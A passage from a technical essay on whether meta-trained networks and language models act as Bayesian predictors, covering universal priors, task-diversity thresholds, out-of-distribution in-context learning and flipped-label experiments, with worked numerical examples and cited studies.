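where the sum runs over the programs p that print x first, with lengths in bits. Every computable task has positive probability under this prior, and a coin with an uncomputable bias has computable neighbours as close as one likes.

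The predictor's total error depends on the task's description length K, the number of bits in the shortest program that generates the task. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) gives Solomonoff's bound for any computable task. The expected sum of the predictor's squared errors over the infinite sequence is at most K ln 2. This is another form of the log(1/prior) bound, with a prior of about 2⁻ᴷ.

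The bound is small for a simple task, but it is 693 for a task whose shortest program has 1,000 bits. Predicting 50% when the true chance is 80% adds 0.18 to the total, so the bound would allow about 3,850 errors of that size. Where a narrower prior would rule a task out, a universal prior therefore only delays learning it, though the delay can be very long for a complicated task.

The prior also depends on the programming language, because a task with a short program in one language may need a long one in another. Li and Teng show that if description lengths in two languages differ by at most c bits, the prior probabilities of a task can differ by a factor of up to 4ᶜ, which is about a million when c is 10.

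No one can compute Solomonoff's predictor exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and some run forever without printing anything. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead approximated it by meta-training networks on the output of random programs. They used a minimal programming language with seven instructions and stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols. These limits reintroduce exclusion, because a program that needs more than 1,000 steps to print its first symbol contributes nothing to training.

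Training used 64 million sequences, with 128 in each of 500,000 steps. Any particular task with a probability below one in 64 million, which corresponds to a description of about 26 bits, would probably never come up. The team notes that a random program could in principle print the works of Shakespeare, but this is extremely unlikely. They also prove that a designer can make useful programs more common without losing universality, as long as every program keeps a positive probability. In their programming language, a different sampling method increased the yield of interesting programs 137-fold.

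All the networks did better than a benchmark calculated from the lengths of the programs that generated the data, and larger networks had lower losses. As the theory predicts, their excess loss was higher on the output of longer programs. Transformers trained on random programs gained only a little accuracy when transferred to 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks are universal.

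A good average result wouldn't guarantee it either. With a universal prior, Li and Teng's worst-case error for an excess training loss of η bits is of order η2ᴷ, and it can occur on infinitely many tasks. Their construction changes the predictions that follow a rare opening sequence. For example, suppose the opening has a probability of one in a million under M, and the altered predictor guesses 50% for each of the next 1,000 binary symbols. This raises the expected training loss by at most a thousandth of a bit, but a task that always begins with that opening gets all 1,000 bad guesses. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft their proofs, which they say they checked and revised.

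Genewein and colleagues show that, in theory, a suitable prompt can make Solomonoff's predictor, which has a universal prior, imitate any computable distribution. This includes the mixture of two coins, which no prompt could produce from a prior over coins of every bias. One prompt that works for any target distribution consists of longer and longer samples from it. This prompt succeeds because the prior already includes a task that generates sequences of this form, so the prompt selects that task and adds nothing to the prior. The prompt may have to be very long, and whether a short one would work is an open problem.

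### Coins that change during the sequence

Some learners seem to abandon a belief when the evidence turns against it. Suppose training uses the 80% coin and the 20% coin, but before each flip there is a 1% chance that the coin in use is swapped for the other. However many heads have come up, the learner gives the 20% coin at least a 1% chance of being in use on the next flip. After a long run with the 80% coin, three tails in a row bring the odds back to about even. After 80 heads and 20 tails, the original two-coin learner would need 60 more tails than heads to reach even odds.

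This is ordinary updating with a different prior, in which each task is a schedule of coins and replacements. The three tails shift posterior probability from schedules without a recent replacement to schedules with one. The prior already included both kinds. The learner gives old flips less weight because in training they often came from a coin that had since been replaced.

In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) showed that networks can learn this kind of inference. They trained several kinds of recurrent networks and transformers on sequences of 256 flips in which the coin's bias changed at hidden points. An exact Bayesian algorithm is known for two of the distributions over change points. In the best training runs, every type of network came close to it, though the simplest recurrent network had a slightly larger error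 on one of the distributions.

In another condition, the bias always changed at the same regularly spaced points, and the networks learned to predict the changes perfectly. An ideal learner with this prior discards its old counts at those points even if the coin's bias never changes, so its forgetting is not a response to bad predictions.

The prior over change points can also be wrong. One of the exact algorithms assumes that a sequence changes at its midpoint with probability one half, that each half then changes at its own midpoint with probability one half, and so on. The team tested networks trained on such sequences on segments of random length. The networks were slightly more robust than the exact algorithm, but those that had matched it best in training tended to be the least robust. Networks trained on the other exact algorithm's prior still followed that algorithm closely in the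 new setting.

A prior that allows for change is often sensible because it stops the learner from becoming too certain of one coin. But the learner with the 1% replacement rate still can't represent a fair coin, and it will adapt too slowly if the coins are replaced every few flips.

### Checking the model

Statisticians have long known that Bayes's rule does not check its own assumptions, and they do the checking separately. George Box set out the division of labour in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). The joint probability of parameters and data is the product of two factors:

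P(τ, x) = P(τ | x) M(x).

The posterior P(τ | x) is used to estimate the task on the assumption that the model is right, while M(x) is used to check that assumption by measuring how surprising the data would be under the model. Evans and Moshonov's check for prior-data conflict is a check of this kind. When the two-coin learner sees 55 heads in 100 flips, its posterior is almost certain of the 80% coin, but the check shows that results no more likely than this one have a total probability of about 1 in 50 million under the model.

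Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics*, defend a related practice, the posterior predictive check. The analyst fits the model, simulates new data from it and compares these with the real data. A model fitted to the 55 heads would simulate the 80% coin, and almost none of its simulations would contain as few as 55 heads. The analyst also chooses what to compare. If the flips strictly alternated, the number of heads would look normal under a fair coin, but the number of changes from heads to tails would not.

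Gelman and Shalizi argue that updating happens within a model, while checking a model is like testing a scientific hypothesis, which can fail even when no rival is available. An analyst whose model fails a check knows that something is wrong but still has to think of a better model. A user can check a meta-trained learner in the same way by recording its log losses, but the learner won't act on the result, so someone has to change its weights or take over its predictions.

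### Reserving probability for something else

Another approach is to give some prior probability to a catch-all hypothesis that all the other hypotheses under consideration are false. The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed this approach in *Scientific Inference* (1970).

A catch-all can work very well if it makes definite predictions. Suppose 1% of the two-coin learner's training episodes had used a coin with a random bias between 0 and 1. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are about 20,000 to 1 that the coin is one of these rather than one of the original two. The learner then predicts 55%, which is correct. Bayes's rule can respond to the bad fit of the original two coins because the catch-all fits better.

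But this catch-all is itself part of the prior. It includes only coins with independent flips, so it would never learn a strictly alternating pattern. A catch-all that covered everything else would need to specify how probable each observation is if some unknown hypothesis is true. Without that probability, Bayes's rule has no likelihood to use.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory About Old Evidence*, avoid the problem by leaving the catch-all's probabilities largely unspecified. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, it takes a share of the catch-all's probability, and the old hypotheses keep their relative odds. This step needs a rule in addition to Bayes's rule. Existing data can then count in favour of the new hypothesis.

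For example, suppose the two coins start with 45% each and the catch-all with 10%. After 55 heads and 45 tails, someone suggests a coin that lands heads 55% of the time and gives it half of the catch-all's initial share. If we recalculate from these starting values using all 100 flips, the odds of the new coin against the 80% coin are about 880,000 to 1. The second rule shows how to add the new hypothesis without disturbing the others, but a person still had to think of it. A learner with frozen weights has no equivalent of this rule.

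### Retraining as revision

The nearest equivalent for a meta-trained learner is further training. Suppose a designer fine-tunes the network on a mixture in which a fraction λ of the sequences come from new tasks and the rest from the original training distribution. The ideal result is a learner with the mixture

(1 − λ)M + λM_new,

where M_new is the mixture over the new tasks. The new tasks now have a total prior probability of at least λ, however rare they were before.

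Li and Teng give bounds for a network whose loss is within η bits of this ideal. The extra prediction error, compared with an ideal learner that specializes in the relevant group of tasks, is at most of the following order:

- On the new tasks, log₂(1/λ) + η/λ.
- On the original tasks, log₂(1/(1 − λ)) + η/(1 − λ).

With λ = 10%, this gives 3.3 + 10η for the new tasks and 0.15 + 1.1η for the original ones. If the new tasks made up only a thousandth of the training distribution, their bound would be 10 + 1,000η. Fine-tuning therefore reduces both an ideal learner's delay and the error that the bound allows an imperfect network. Keeping the original tasks in the mixture limits how much the network can forget about them.

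These bounds assume that fine-tuning brings the loss within η of the ideal. Fine-tuning also requires sequences from the new tasks, so a designer can use it only after identifying what was missing from the prior. Once the weights are frozen again, the four premises apply to the new mixture.

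## Whether trained networks follow the Bayesian account outside their prior

The long waits, false certainty and fixed prior described so far are properties of M, the ideal predictor. A trained network has them only if it also matches M on data from unfamiliar tasks. Mikulik and colleagues found a near-perfect match, but they tested their networks only on tasks from the training distribution. Their result therefore doesn't establish whether the match holds on unfamiliar tasks.

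### Many predictors with the same training loss

For the learner trained on an 80% coin and a 20% coin, a "switching" predictor could copy M unless between 45 and 55 of the first 100 flips are heads. In that case, it would use the share of heads so far as its probability of heads on the next flip. Either training coin produces such a count only about once in 70 million episodes. The expected training losses of the two predictors on that flip therefore differ by about two billionths of a nat, which is too little for any realistic training run to distinguish them.

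With the 55% coin, about half of all runs produce a count in this range. After 55 heads and 45 tails, M predicts 80%, while the switching predictor correctly predicts 55%. A third predictor could just as easily jump to 99%. Which of them a network ends up resembling depends on the architecture, the optimizer and the starting weights, which together favour some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. The training loss has little effect. A network's departures from M can therefore make its predictions on an unfamiliar task better or worse.

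### A finite list of tasks and the distribution behind it

The right prior to compare a network with isn't always obvious. Suppose a designer draws 1,000 coin biases uniformly between 0 and 1, then uses only those 1,000 coins in training. The finite prior gives each of these coins a probability of 1/1,000 and every other coin zero. The wider prior is the uniform distribution from which the designer drew the biases. The predictor with the finite prior has the lowest possible training loss, because training includes no other coins.

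For coins, the choice makes little difference because 1,000 random biases leave only narrow gaps. The gaps are much larger when a task has many dimensions. If a task is eight regression coefficients, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, a typical new task is still about 0.9 away from its nearest neighbour in a list of 32,768 tasks. Predicting from that neighbour adds about 0.8 to the squared error. Halving the distance would take about 256 (2⁸) times as many tasks.

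### The diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on this eight-coefficient problem. Each prompt contained up to 16 examples with a noise variance σ² of 0.25, and the network had to predict each outcome from the examples before it. They drew a list of tasks from the standard normal distribution, trained only on that list, and repeated this with lists of different lengths. Each training run in the main experiment used 128 million sequences.

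Exact formulas exist for both reference predictors:

- Under the finite prior, the best estimate of the coefficients is a weighted average of the listed tasks. The weight of task wᵢ is proportional to exp(−Sᵢ/2σ²), where Sᵢ is the sum of its squared errors on the examples so far.
- Under the wider prior, the best estimate is ridge regression, (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X holds the inputs and y the outcomes. The list of training tasks doesn't appear in this formula.

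With up to about 64 tasks, the networks behaved like the finite-prior predictor. They did very well on the listed tasks and badly on new ones. With longer lists they moved towards ridge regression. The team also tested new tasks on the paths between pairs of listed tasks, and the results at the middle of these paths show the change:

| Tasks in the training list | Network's error on new tasks midway between two listed ones |
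|---|---|
| 32 | Same as the finite-prior predictor, well above ridge |
| 1,024 | Below the finite-prior predictor, still above ridge |
| 32,768 | Same as ridge |

The finite-prior predictor itself failed on these midway tasks at every list length in the table.

More training on the same list of tasks pushed the network towards memorizing it only when the list was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above that threshold, extra training brought the network closer to ridge regression, although the finite-prior predictor would have had a lower training loss. Too little data seems an unlikely reason, because even with 32,768 tasks the network had seen each one in about 3,900 sequences.

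Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network simply stores an imprecise copy of the tasks. They blurred the finite prior by replacing each listed task with a small normal distribution around it, using the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred predictor. The threshold also rose only from roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ tasks as the number of coefficients went from 8 to 32, even though the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, lowered the threshold. In a small transformer, adding layers or widening the embeddings raised it.

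Raventós and colleagues call the network "non-Bayesian" because it departs from the exact Bayesian predictor for its training distribution, whose prior covers only a finite set of tasks. Above the threshold, its predictions were still close to those of an exact Bayesian predictor with the wider prior. The new tasks also came from the same normal distribution as the training tasks, so the experiment shows generalization to unseen tasks within that distribution but doesn't test extrapolation beyond it.

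### A preference for simple predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, ask why training would select ridge regression when memorizing gives a lower loss. They trained transformers on lists of tasks in three settings, which were drawing balls from urns, linear regression and classification. In each setting, the networks mostly behaved like one of two predictors, one corresponding to the finite prior and the other to the wider prior. With lists of medium length, a network first approached the wider-prior predictor and later moved to the finite-prior one, so its ability to solve new tasks appeared and then faded.

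Their explanation treats training itself as a kind of Bayesian inference about which predictor to use. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of the finite-prior predictor are

γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_finite^β − K_wide^β).

ΔL is the finite-prior predictor's advantage in training loss. K is the length in bits of each predictor's code and data after compression, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the networks' outputs. A finite-prior predictor must store every task on the list, so its K grows with the list. Early in training, N is small and the complexity term favours the wider prior. As N grows, the loss term can overtake it. The crossover comes at

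N* = [ln 2 × (K_finite^β − K_wide^β)/(γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)),

which rises faster than in proportion to the number of tasks. If the list is so long that the two predictors have almost the same loss, ΔL is close to zero and the crossover may never come in practice.

With just three fitted constants for each combination of settings, the formula closely reproduced the networks' predictions. In regression it accounted for 97% of the variance on average. In three of the classification conditions, it fitted well only after the team multiplied the code size of one predictor by five.

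The two teams disagree about very long training. Raventós and colleagues trained a small transformer for up to two million steps and found that, above its threshold, it kept moving closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that distance to the finite-prior predictor matters too. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks approached both predictors over 100,000 steps, but approached the finite-prior one faster. They infer that with enough training the networks would probably end up memorizing the training tasks. This is an extrapolation, and some of their networks levelled off before reaching the finite-prior predictor. In practice, a network's behaviour depends on how close it was to each predictor when training stopped.

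Part of the disagreement is about what "prior" means. A network that behaves like ridge regression is approximately Bayesian if the prior includes a preference for simple predictors, but not if the prior is just the list of training tasks. Both descriptions give the same predictions on a new task. However, choosing the prior after seeing the results is risky, because almost any behaviour looks Bayesian under some prior. Wurgaft and colleagues reduce this risk by fixing the two candidate predictors in advance and checking their formula on training runs not used to fit it.

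The formula also implies that a network does not revise its prior during an episode, because training fixes the weight on each predictor. A network that starts halfway between the two predictors would stay halfway, however badly the listed tasks fit the examples. A full Bayesian who was unsure between the two priors would move towards the wider one once the examples stopped fitting any listed task. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to sequences from listed tasks, so it is unclear whether real networks behave this way on new tasks.

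### Leaving out part of the task space

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested extrapolation more directly. Each regression task was a vector of length 1 in ten dimensions, which can be pictured as a point on a sphere. Training used only points within a chosen angle of a fixed pole, a region called a cap. They trained 12 transformers with caps from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, then tested them with 50-example prompts on tasks from narrow bands at every distance from the pole.

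With caps narrower than about 120°, the networks did well inside the cap and worse outside it. With wider caps, they did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost opposite the pole. Adding noise with a variance of 0.25 moved this transition to about 135°.

The missing region is smaller than these angles make it sound. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a 120° cap covers about 94% of it and a 135° cap more than 99%. But coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the change stayed near 120° when the team varied the number of dimensions, and in three dimensions a 120° cap covers only 75% of the sphere.

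An exact Bayesian whose prior covers only the cap would do worse than the trained networks. Goddard and colleagues represent this Bayesian's answer by the task inside the cap that is nearest to the true task. With a 120° cap and a true task 175° from the pole, the nearest task is 55° away, which adds about 0.85 to the squared error. The networks had a much lower error, so their success depended on departing from exact Bayesian inference.

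This reference line can exaggerate the Bayesian's error. It is not a computed posterior, because the integrals are intractable. A posterior mean averages over tasks, and the average of points on a sphere lies inside the sphere. If the true task is exactly opposite the pole, every point on the cap's edge is equally near to it. Predicting from one of those points adds 1 to the squared error, but predicting from their even average adds only 0.25. In the experiments without noise, the exact posterior doesn't exist once there are enough examples, because no task in the cap fits them all. Neither problem accounts for the result, since the networks with wide caps did about as well outside the cap as inside.

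Above 120°, the networks learned something resembling ordinary least squares, which fits coefficients to the examples with no prior. Unlike least squares, they still had some error after ten noiseless examples. Networks with narrow caps beat least squares on familiar tasks when they had only a few examples, which is the usual benefit of a strong prior, but the same prior made them do poorly outside the cap.

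The outcome depends on the number of training tasks as well as the angle. In a larger set of 480 networks, trained on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, those trained on few tasks from a wide cap did poorly even on tasks inside it. Changing the depth from two layers to ten didn't affect the angle. A classification problem and two nonlinear regression problems showed similar changes, at angles between about 60° and 135°.

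### Missing directions and weak directions

Even a narrow cap contains tasks with some component in every direction. A network has much less information when training leaves out a direction completely. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (2025), which Goddard and colleagues cite, Hill, Eyre and Creager found that transformers failed on tasks at right angles to all the training tasks.

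An exact Bayesian predictor also fails when the real task lies outside its prior. Suppose the training tasks use only the first five of ten coefficients, with the rest always zero, and the real task's coefficient vector has length 1 and uses only the last five. The posterior puts all its probability on zero for those five coefficients, whatever the examples are. The predictions therefore have an extra squared error of at least 1, however long the context is.

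Two other teams studied regression outside the training distribution in 2025. Wang and colleagues extended a Bayesian analysis of Gaussian regression to unfamiliar tasks, and Kwon and colleagues studied tasks from low-dimensional subspaces in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*. Azizian and Hasan cite both studies, along with work by Goddard and colleagues, as showing that in-context learning extrapolates "only to a limited extent".

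A direction can also be present in training but weak. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, analyse this case for a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism in transformers. They derive an exact formula for the error when the coefficients vary differently in use than in training. One term depends on how well the two patterns of variation align, and they report that this measure also predicts the errors of ordinary transformers.

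In the main example, tasks have 120 coefficients, prompts have 240 examples and the noise variance is 0.01. Across training tasks, the coefficients' variances fall in even steps from about 2 for the strongest to 0.017 for the weakest. Each test task has only one nonzero coefficient. More training tasks lowered the error on test tasks that were well aligned with the training tasks, but could raise it on badly aligned ones.

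The formula shows how much of the error comes from the prior. With unlimited training tasks, the trained attention layer keeps about 3% of a test task's weakest coefficient in its estimate. Exact Bayesian inference with the same prior and the same examples would keep about 63%. The difference comes from the architecture. Linear attention multiplies each input by its outcome and averages the results, so the other coefficients act like a large amount of noise. Exact Bayesian inference separates the coefficients, which leaves only the real noise, and that is small.

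### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar inputs

Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, keep the distribution of tasks fixed and change the inputs. In training, every input is one of K orthogonal vectors, and each task assigns an outcome to each vector through a linear rule. The query repeats an input from the prompt, so a network can answer by finding the matching example and copying its outcome.

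The network has one attention layer, which predicts a weighted average of the outcomes in the prompt. Training teaches it to put nearly all the weight on examples whose input matches the query. Deng and colleagues work out what happens to these weights when the inputs come from a new set of K vectors:

- If the new vectors differ only slightly from the old ones, the error stays small.
- If they are at right angles to all the old ones, every attention score is zero. The network then gives each outcome the same weight, which is no better than guessing.
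- Even if they span the same space as the old ones, the network can fail. When the query points in the direction of the average training input, its attention score with every example is again zero.

In all three cases, the prompt still contains the right answer. A Bayesian who assumed a linear rule with normally distributed coefficients would find it, because changing the inputs doesn't change that assumption. But the training data don't require a network to make this assumption. They contain only the K original vectors, so what the network does with other inputs doesn't affect the training loss. Deng and colleagues study a network with a fixed form, and deeper networks might learn a more general way of matching.

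Goddard and colleagues suggest that networks sometimes fail on new inputs because the training inputs varied too little. When they varied the diversity of the inputs as they had varied that of the tasks, they saw a similar but noisier change. They also cite Yadlowsky and colleagues, whose transformers largely failed on new kinds of functions relating inputs to outcomes, even after training on diverse tasks.

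Networks therefore perform best on a new task when it is another instance of a rule already needed in training, such as fitting a line, and when training included tasks in all directions. They perform badly if either condition fails or if the inputs require matches that training never required. Most of this evidence comes from linear regression, where one simple procedure solves every task in the space, and other problems may have no such procedure.

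### Networks that output posteriors

Some networks have to report their uncertainty as well as a prediction. Scientists who can simulate a process but can't calculate its likelihood often train a network on simulated data sets to output a posterior over the simulator's parameters. This method, called neural simulation-based inference, is effectively meta-training. The simulator generates the training tasks, so any error in it becomes an error in the prior over tasks.

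Suppose a simulator generates 100 measurements of an unknown quantity with a noise standard deviation of 1, but the real instrument's is 3. As in Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, with a broad prior, even a network that reproduces the exact posterior has 95% intervals that cover the true value only 49% of the time.

A trained network may do worse than the exact posterior, which depends only on the average of the measurements. The network receives all the measurements and could also respond to their spread. For example, it might add to its estimate a tenth of the amount by which the sample variance exceeds 2. In simulated data, the variance exceeds 2 less than once in ten million data sets, so this term has no noticeable effect on the training loss. In the real data, the variance is about 9, so the term shifts the estimate by about 0.7, and the interval covers the true value only about 6%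 of the time.

Checking the network on fresh simulations would reveal neither problem, because the simulations have the same wrong noise level. Drawing a new noise level for each simulated data set would help with both. The width of the exact posterior's interval would then depend on the spread of the measurements, and the network's training would include data with a large spread.

### Inherited error and added error

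The noise example contains two errors with different causes. Inherited error is the error that exact Bayes would also make with the same wrong prior. Added error is the further effect of the network's departure from exact Bayes. If the data come from P* and the network gives a sequence x the probability Q(x), its expected excess log loss is

D(P*‖M) + E[log (M(x)/Q(x))],

where the expectation is over sequences from P*. D(P*‖M) is the inherited part and the remaining term is the added part. On average over training tasks, the added part is D(M‖Q), which can't be negative. On an excluded task it can be, because nothing prevents the network from being closer to the truth than M is.

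The two-coin learner illustrates this on the 55% coin. After 55 heads and 45 tails, M predicts 80%. The following table gives the excess loss on the next flip, in nats, for three possible networks:

| Network's prediction | Inherited | Added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.159 | 0 | 0.159 |
| 70% | 0.159 | −0.109 | 0.050 |
| 90% | 0.159 | 0.247 | 0.406 |

For squared error, Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use a similar split. Let f be the true value, b the exact Bayesian's prediction and m the network's. Then

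(m − f)² = (b − f)² + (m − b)² + 2(m − b)(b − f).

If tasks come from the training distribution, the last term averages to zero, because b is the average of f given the data. The expected error is then the posterior variance, which no predictor can avoid, plus a second nonnegative term that Wakayama and Suzuki call the Bayes gap. For a transformer that gives every example equal attention, they prove an upper bound on the gap that falls as the number of training prompts grows.

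For an excluded task, f no longer equals b on average, so the last term remains. It is negative when the network's prediction differs from b in the direction of the truth. The total error can then be small even though the Bayes gap is large, as happened with the transformers that behaved like ridge regression on new tasks. Wakayama and Suzuki also consider the case where the input distribution changes but the task distribution does not. The added error is then entirely in the Bayes gap, and their bound on it grows in proportion to the distance between the old and new input distributions. This agrees with Deng and colleagues' analysis, in which the error came from the network rather than from the assumption of a linear rule.

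### Testing for the difference

A poor result on an unfamiliar task doesn't reveal which kind of error caused it. To find out, a researcher can compare the network with an exact Bayesian that has the same wrong prior:

1. Write down the distribution that the training loop actually used. If it drew from a finite list, keep both the list and the distribution behind it, because the two priors can give very different predictions.
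2. Generate sequences from the unfamiliar task.
3. Compute the exact Bayesian's predictions on those sequences, with a formula where one exists and otherwise with a sampling method such as MCMC.
4. Run the network on the same sequences. The exact Bayesian's excess loss is the inherited error, and the difference between the two losses is the added error.
5. Repeat the comparison on training tasks. A clear difference there means that the network never learned the Bayesian predictor in the first place.

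Raventós and colleagues made this comparison with both priors, and Zhu and colleagues used MCMC to make a similar one for networks that receive example data sets. In Azizian and Hasan's experiments with light- and heavy-tailed priors, the ridge baseline serves the same purpose for the networks trained on normally distributed tasks. The comparison suggests that these networks' trouble with distant tasks was error beyond the baseline's.

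The exact predictions sometimes require too much computation, and they don't exist after an impossible observation. Training several networks from different starting weights still gives some evidence about whether they follow M. The networks all have the same M, so if their training losses are nearly equal but they disagree on an unfamiliar task, the disagreement must come from added error. Agreement is weaker evidence, because networks with the same architecture can depart from M in the same way.

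The remedy for a network's error depends on whether an exact Bayesian with the same prior would also make it. If so, further training on the same distribution won't correct the error, and the designer has to add the missing tasks. If only the network makes the error, the prior may already be adequate, and the designer can try a larger network, longer training or more frequent sampling of the rare tasks.

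## Language models given examples that contradict their training

Comparing a network with an exact Bayesian requires knowing the network's training distribution. Nobody can write down that distribution for a large language model, so the evidence there is less direct.

### Pretraining as meta-training

Pretraining a language model on text resembles the training loop for coins. Each document acts as an episode, and its subject, author, language and format together act as the task. The network predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the earlier ones, so it can lower its loss by inferring the kind of document from its opening. A prompt that lists film reviews with their labels is likewise the opening of a document, and the model has to infer the rule for continuing it.

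No designer chose the task probabilities in a language model's training data. They depend on what people happened to write, how developers filtered it and how the text is divided into tasks. Post-training, in which developers fine-tune the model on instructions and human preferences, then changes the distribution again. A language model's task prior can therefore only be inferred from its behaviour.

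One method is to fit a learning curve. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) fits a formula that relates a model's predictions to the number of examples in the prompt, with separate terms for the task prior and the efficiency of learning. The two terms are easy to confuse. Suppose each example adds b nats to the log odds of the right task, and the task reaches even odds after 32 examples. If b is 0.2, the prior odds against the task were about 600 to 1. If b is 0.5, they were about 9 million to 1. The curve is steeper in the second case, so a researcher can distinguish the two by measuring the model's probabilities at many context lengths, but not from its accuracy at one length.

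### Flipped labels

In the best-known test of a language model's prior, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*) gave models prompts with 16 examples from each of two classes and swapped the labels, so that, for example, positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa. They did this for six tasks and scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that follows the examples should score well below 50%.

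The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with ordinary labels to 22.5% when all the labels in its examples were flipped. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every answer it gave with ordinary labels. Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the GPT-3 models, the largest of which has about 175 billion parameters, fell only to chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the labels' usual meanings emerges as models get larger.

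*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports the same pattern with 16 examples but describes it as sensitivity to noise. If the flipped labels were mistakes, following them would make a model less accurate.

A low prior doesn't easily explain the failures. Suppose that 90% of labels have their usual meaning under the ordinary rule, and only 10% do under the flipped rule. Each example from the flipped rule adds 1.76 nats of evidence for that rule on average. About eight examples would overcome a prior of one in a million, and 32 would overcome prior odds of more than 10²⁴ to 1 against it. A model that still uses the usual meanings after 32 examples must give the flipped rule almost no prior probability or extract far less evidence from each example than this calculation assumes.

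### Whether the old meanings disappear

In this test, Wei and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels but kept the number of examples fixed. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), Kossen, Gal and Rainforth measured the predictions of LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with every number of examples that fit in the context. They also recorded the models' probabilities, which can change a great deal while accuracy stays the same.

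Accuracy on flipped labels rose well above guessing, even for some of the smaller models, so Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim that small models don't respond to them. But the models' confidence levelled off below its level with ordinary labels. The team measured confidence by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly. On film reviews, the entropy at the maximum context length was 0.52 higher with flipped labels for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and 0.17 higher for the 70-billion-parameter version. On news topics, the larger model had the larger gap, at 1.00 compared with 0.75 for the smaller one.

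The team also replaced the labels with "A" and "B". The models learned both assignments of letters about equally easily. They learned these labels more slowly than the ordinary ones but faster than the flipped ones, as one would expect if the prior favours the ordinary meanings. Instructions that announced the flip helped at first but eventually made no difference.

Kossen and colleagues infer that pretraining has a permanent effect on label meanings that examples can't overcome. An exact Bayesian that gave the flipped rule any positive prior probability would eventually become as confident as with ordinary labels, but one whose prior excluded the rule could plateau. For example, a learner whose prior allowed at most 70% of labels to be flipped would end up giving the flipped label a probability of about 70%, which is better than guessing but well short of certainty. The experiment can't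 confirm this explanation. The models also ran out of context, so the apparent plateau could be a slow rise.

The team also gave the same models a task that could not have been in their training data, which was to tell which of two team members had written a private message. All but one of the models learned to do this better than chance. The two writing styles were new to the models, but telling authors apart by style is a familiar kind of problem. The result is therefore compatible with a prior that covers many such problems without containing this exact one.

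### Flipped labels in later models

Studies from 2025 reach conflicting conclusions. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight examples. Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 90.4% of film reviews correctly. After eight examples with flipped labels, it gave the flipped label for 52.6% of reviews.

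Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot override label meanings, and reports an override rate of zero. However, the measure counts an answer as an override only if it matches both the original label and the flipped one. These are never the same, so the rate is zero by definition. The other figures suggest that the models were still learning the flipped labels. On sentiment tasks, one flipped example reduced accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight reduced it by more than 40.

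*Semantic Anchors* also conflicts with *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), in which every model tested learned flipped tasks from examples. Some of these models had only 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, and some replaced attention with a recurrent memory. The models with attention improved most as the number of examples grew. However, improved performance doesn't show that the old meanings were gone.

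Changing the model's weights is more reliable than prompting. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) uses a task in which the model decides whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, and swaps the answers "yes" and "no". The model did very badly with prompting alone and much better after fine-tuning, especially when the training inputs also contained examples. None of these studies tested the frontier models of 2026, so it is unknown whether those models have the same difficulty.

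### Hundreds of examples

Longer contexts allow a stronger test because they can hold more examples. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro up to hundreds of examples with flipped labels. They reported that enough examples could override the biases from pretraining, and that accuracy approached the level for ordinary labels. This is evidence against those biases permanently lowering accuracy, at least in that model.

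Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model such learning as a choice between a target behaviour and all others. The log odds of the target behaviour start at the prior, as in Bayes's rule, but the evidence from N examples grows in proportion to N^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. The formula closely fitted the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sets of yes-or-no questions. The team chose these questions because they expected 128 examples or fewer to be enough, so the fit may be worse where learning is harder. The flipped-label task that they took from Agarwal and colleagues needed many more examples.

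The delay can be much longer if each new example provides less evidence than the last. An ideal learner needed about 36 flips for the 80% coin with a prior of 1 in 1,000. If α were one half and the first flip provided as much evidence as before, the delay would be 36², or about 1,300 flips. With a prior of 1 in a million, it would be about 5,100, so making the task a thousand times rarer would quadruple the delay instead of doubling it.

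### Rare tasks stated in words

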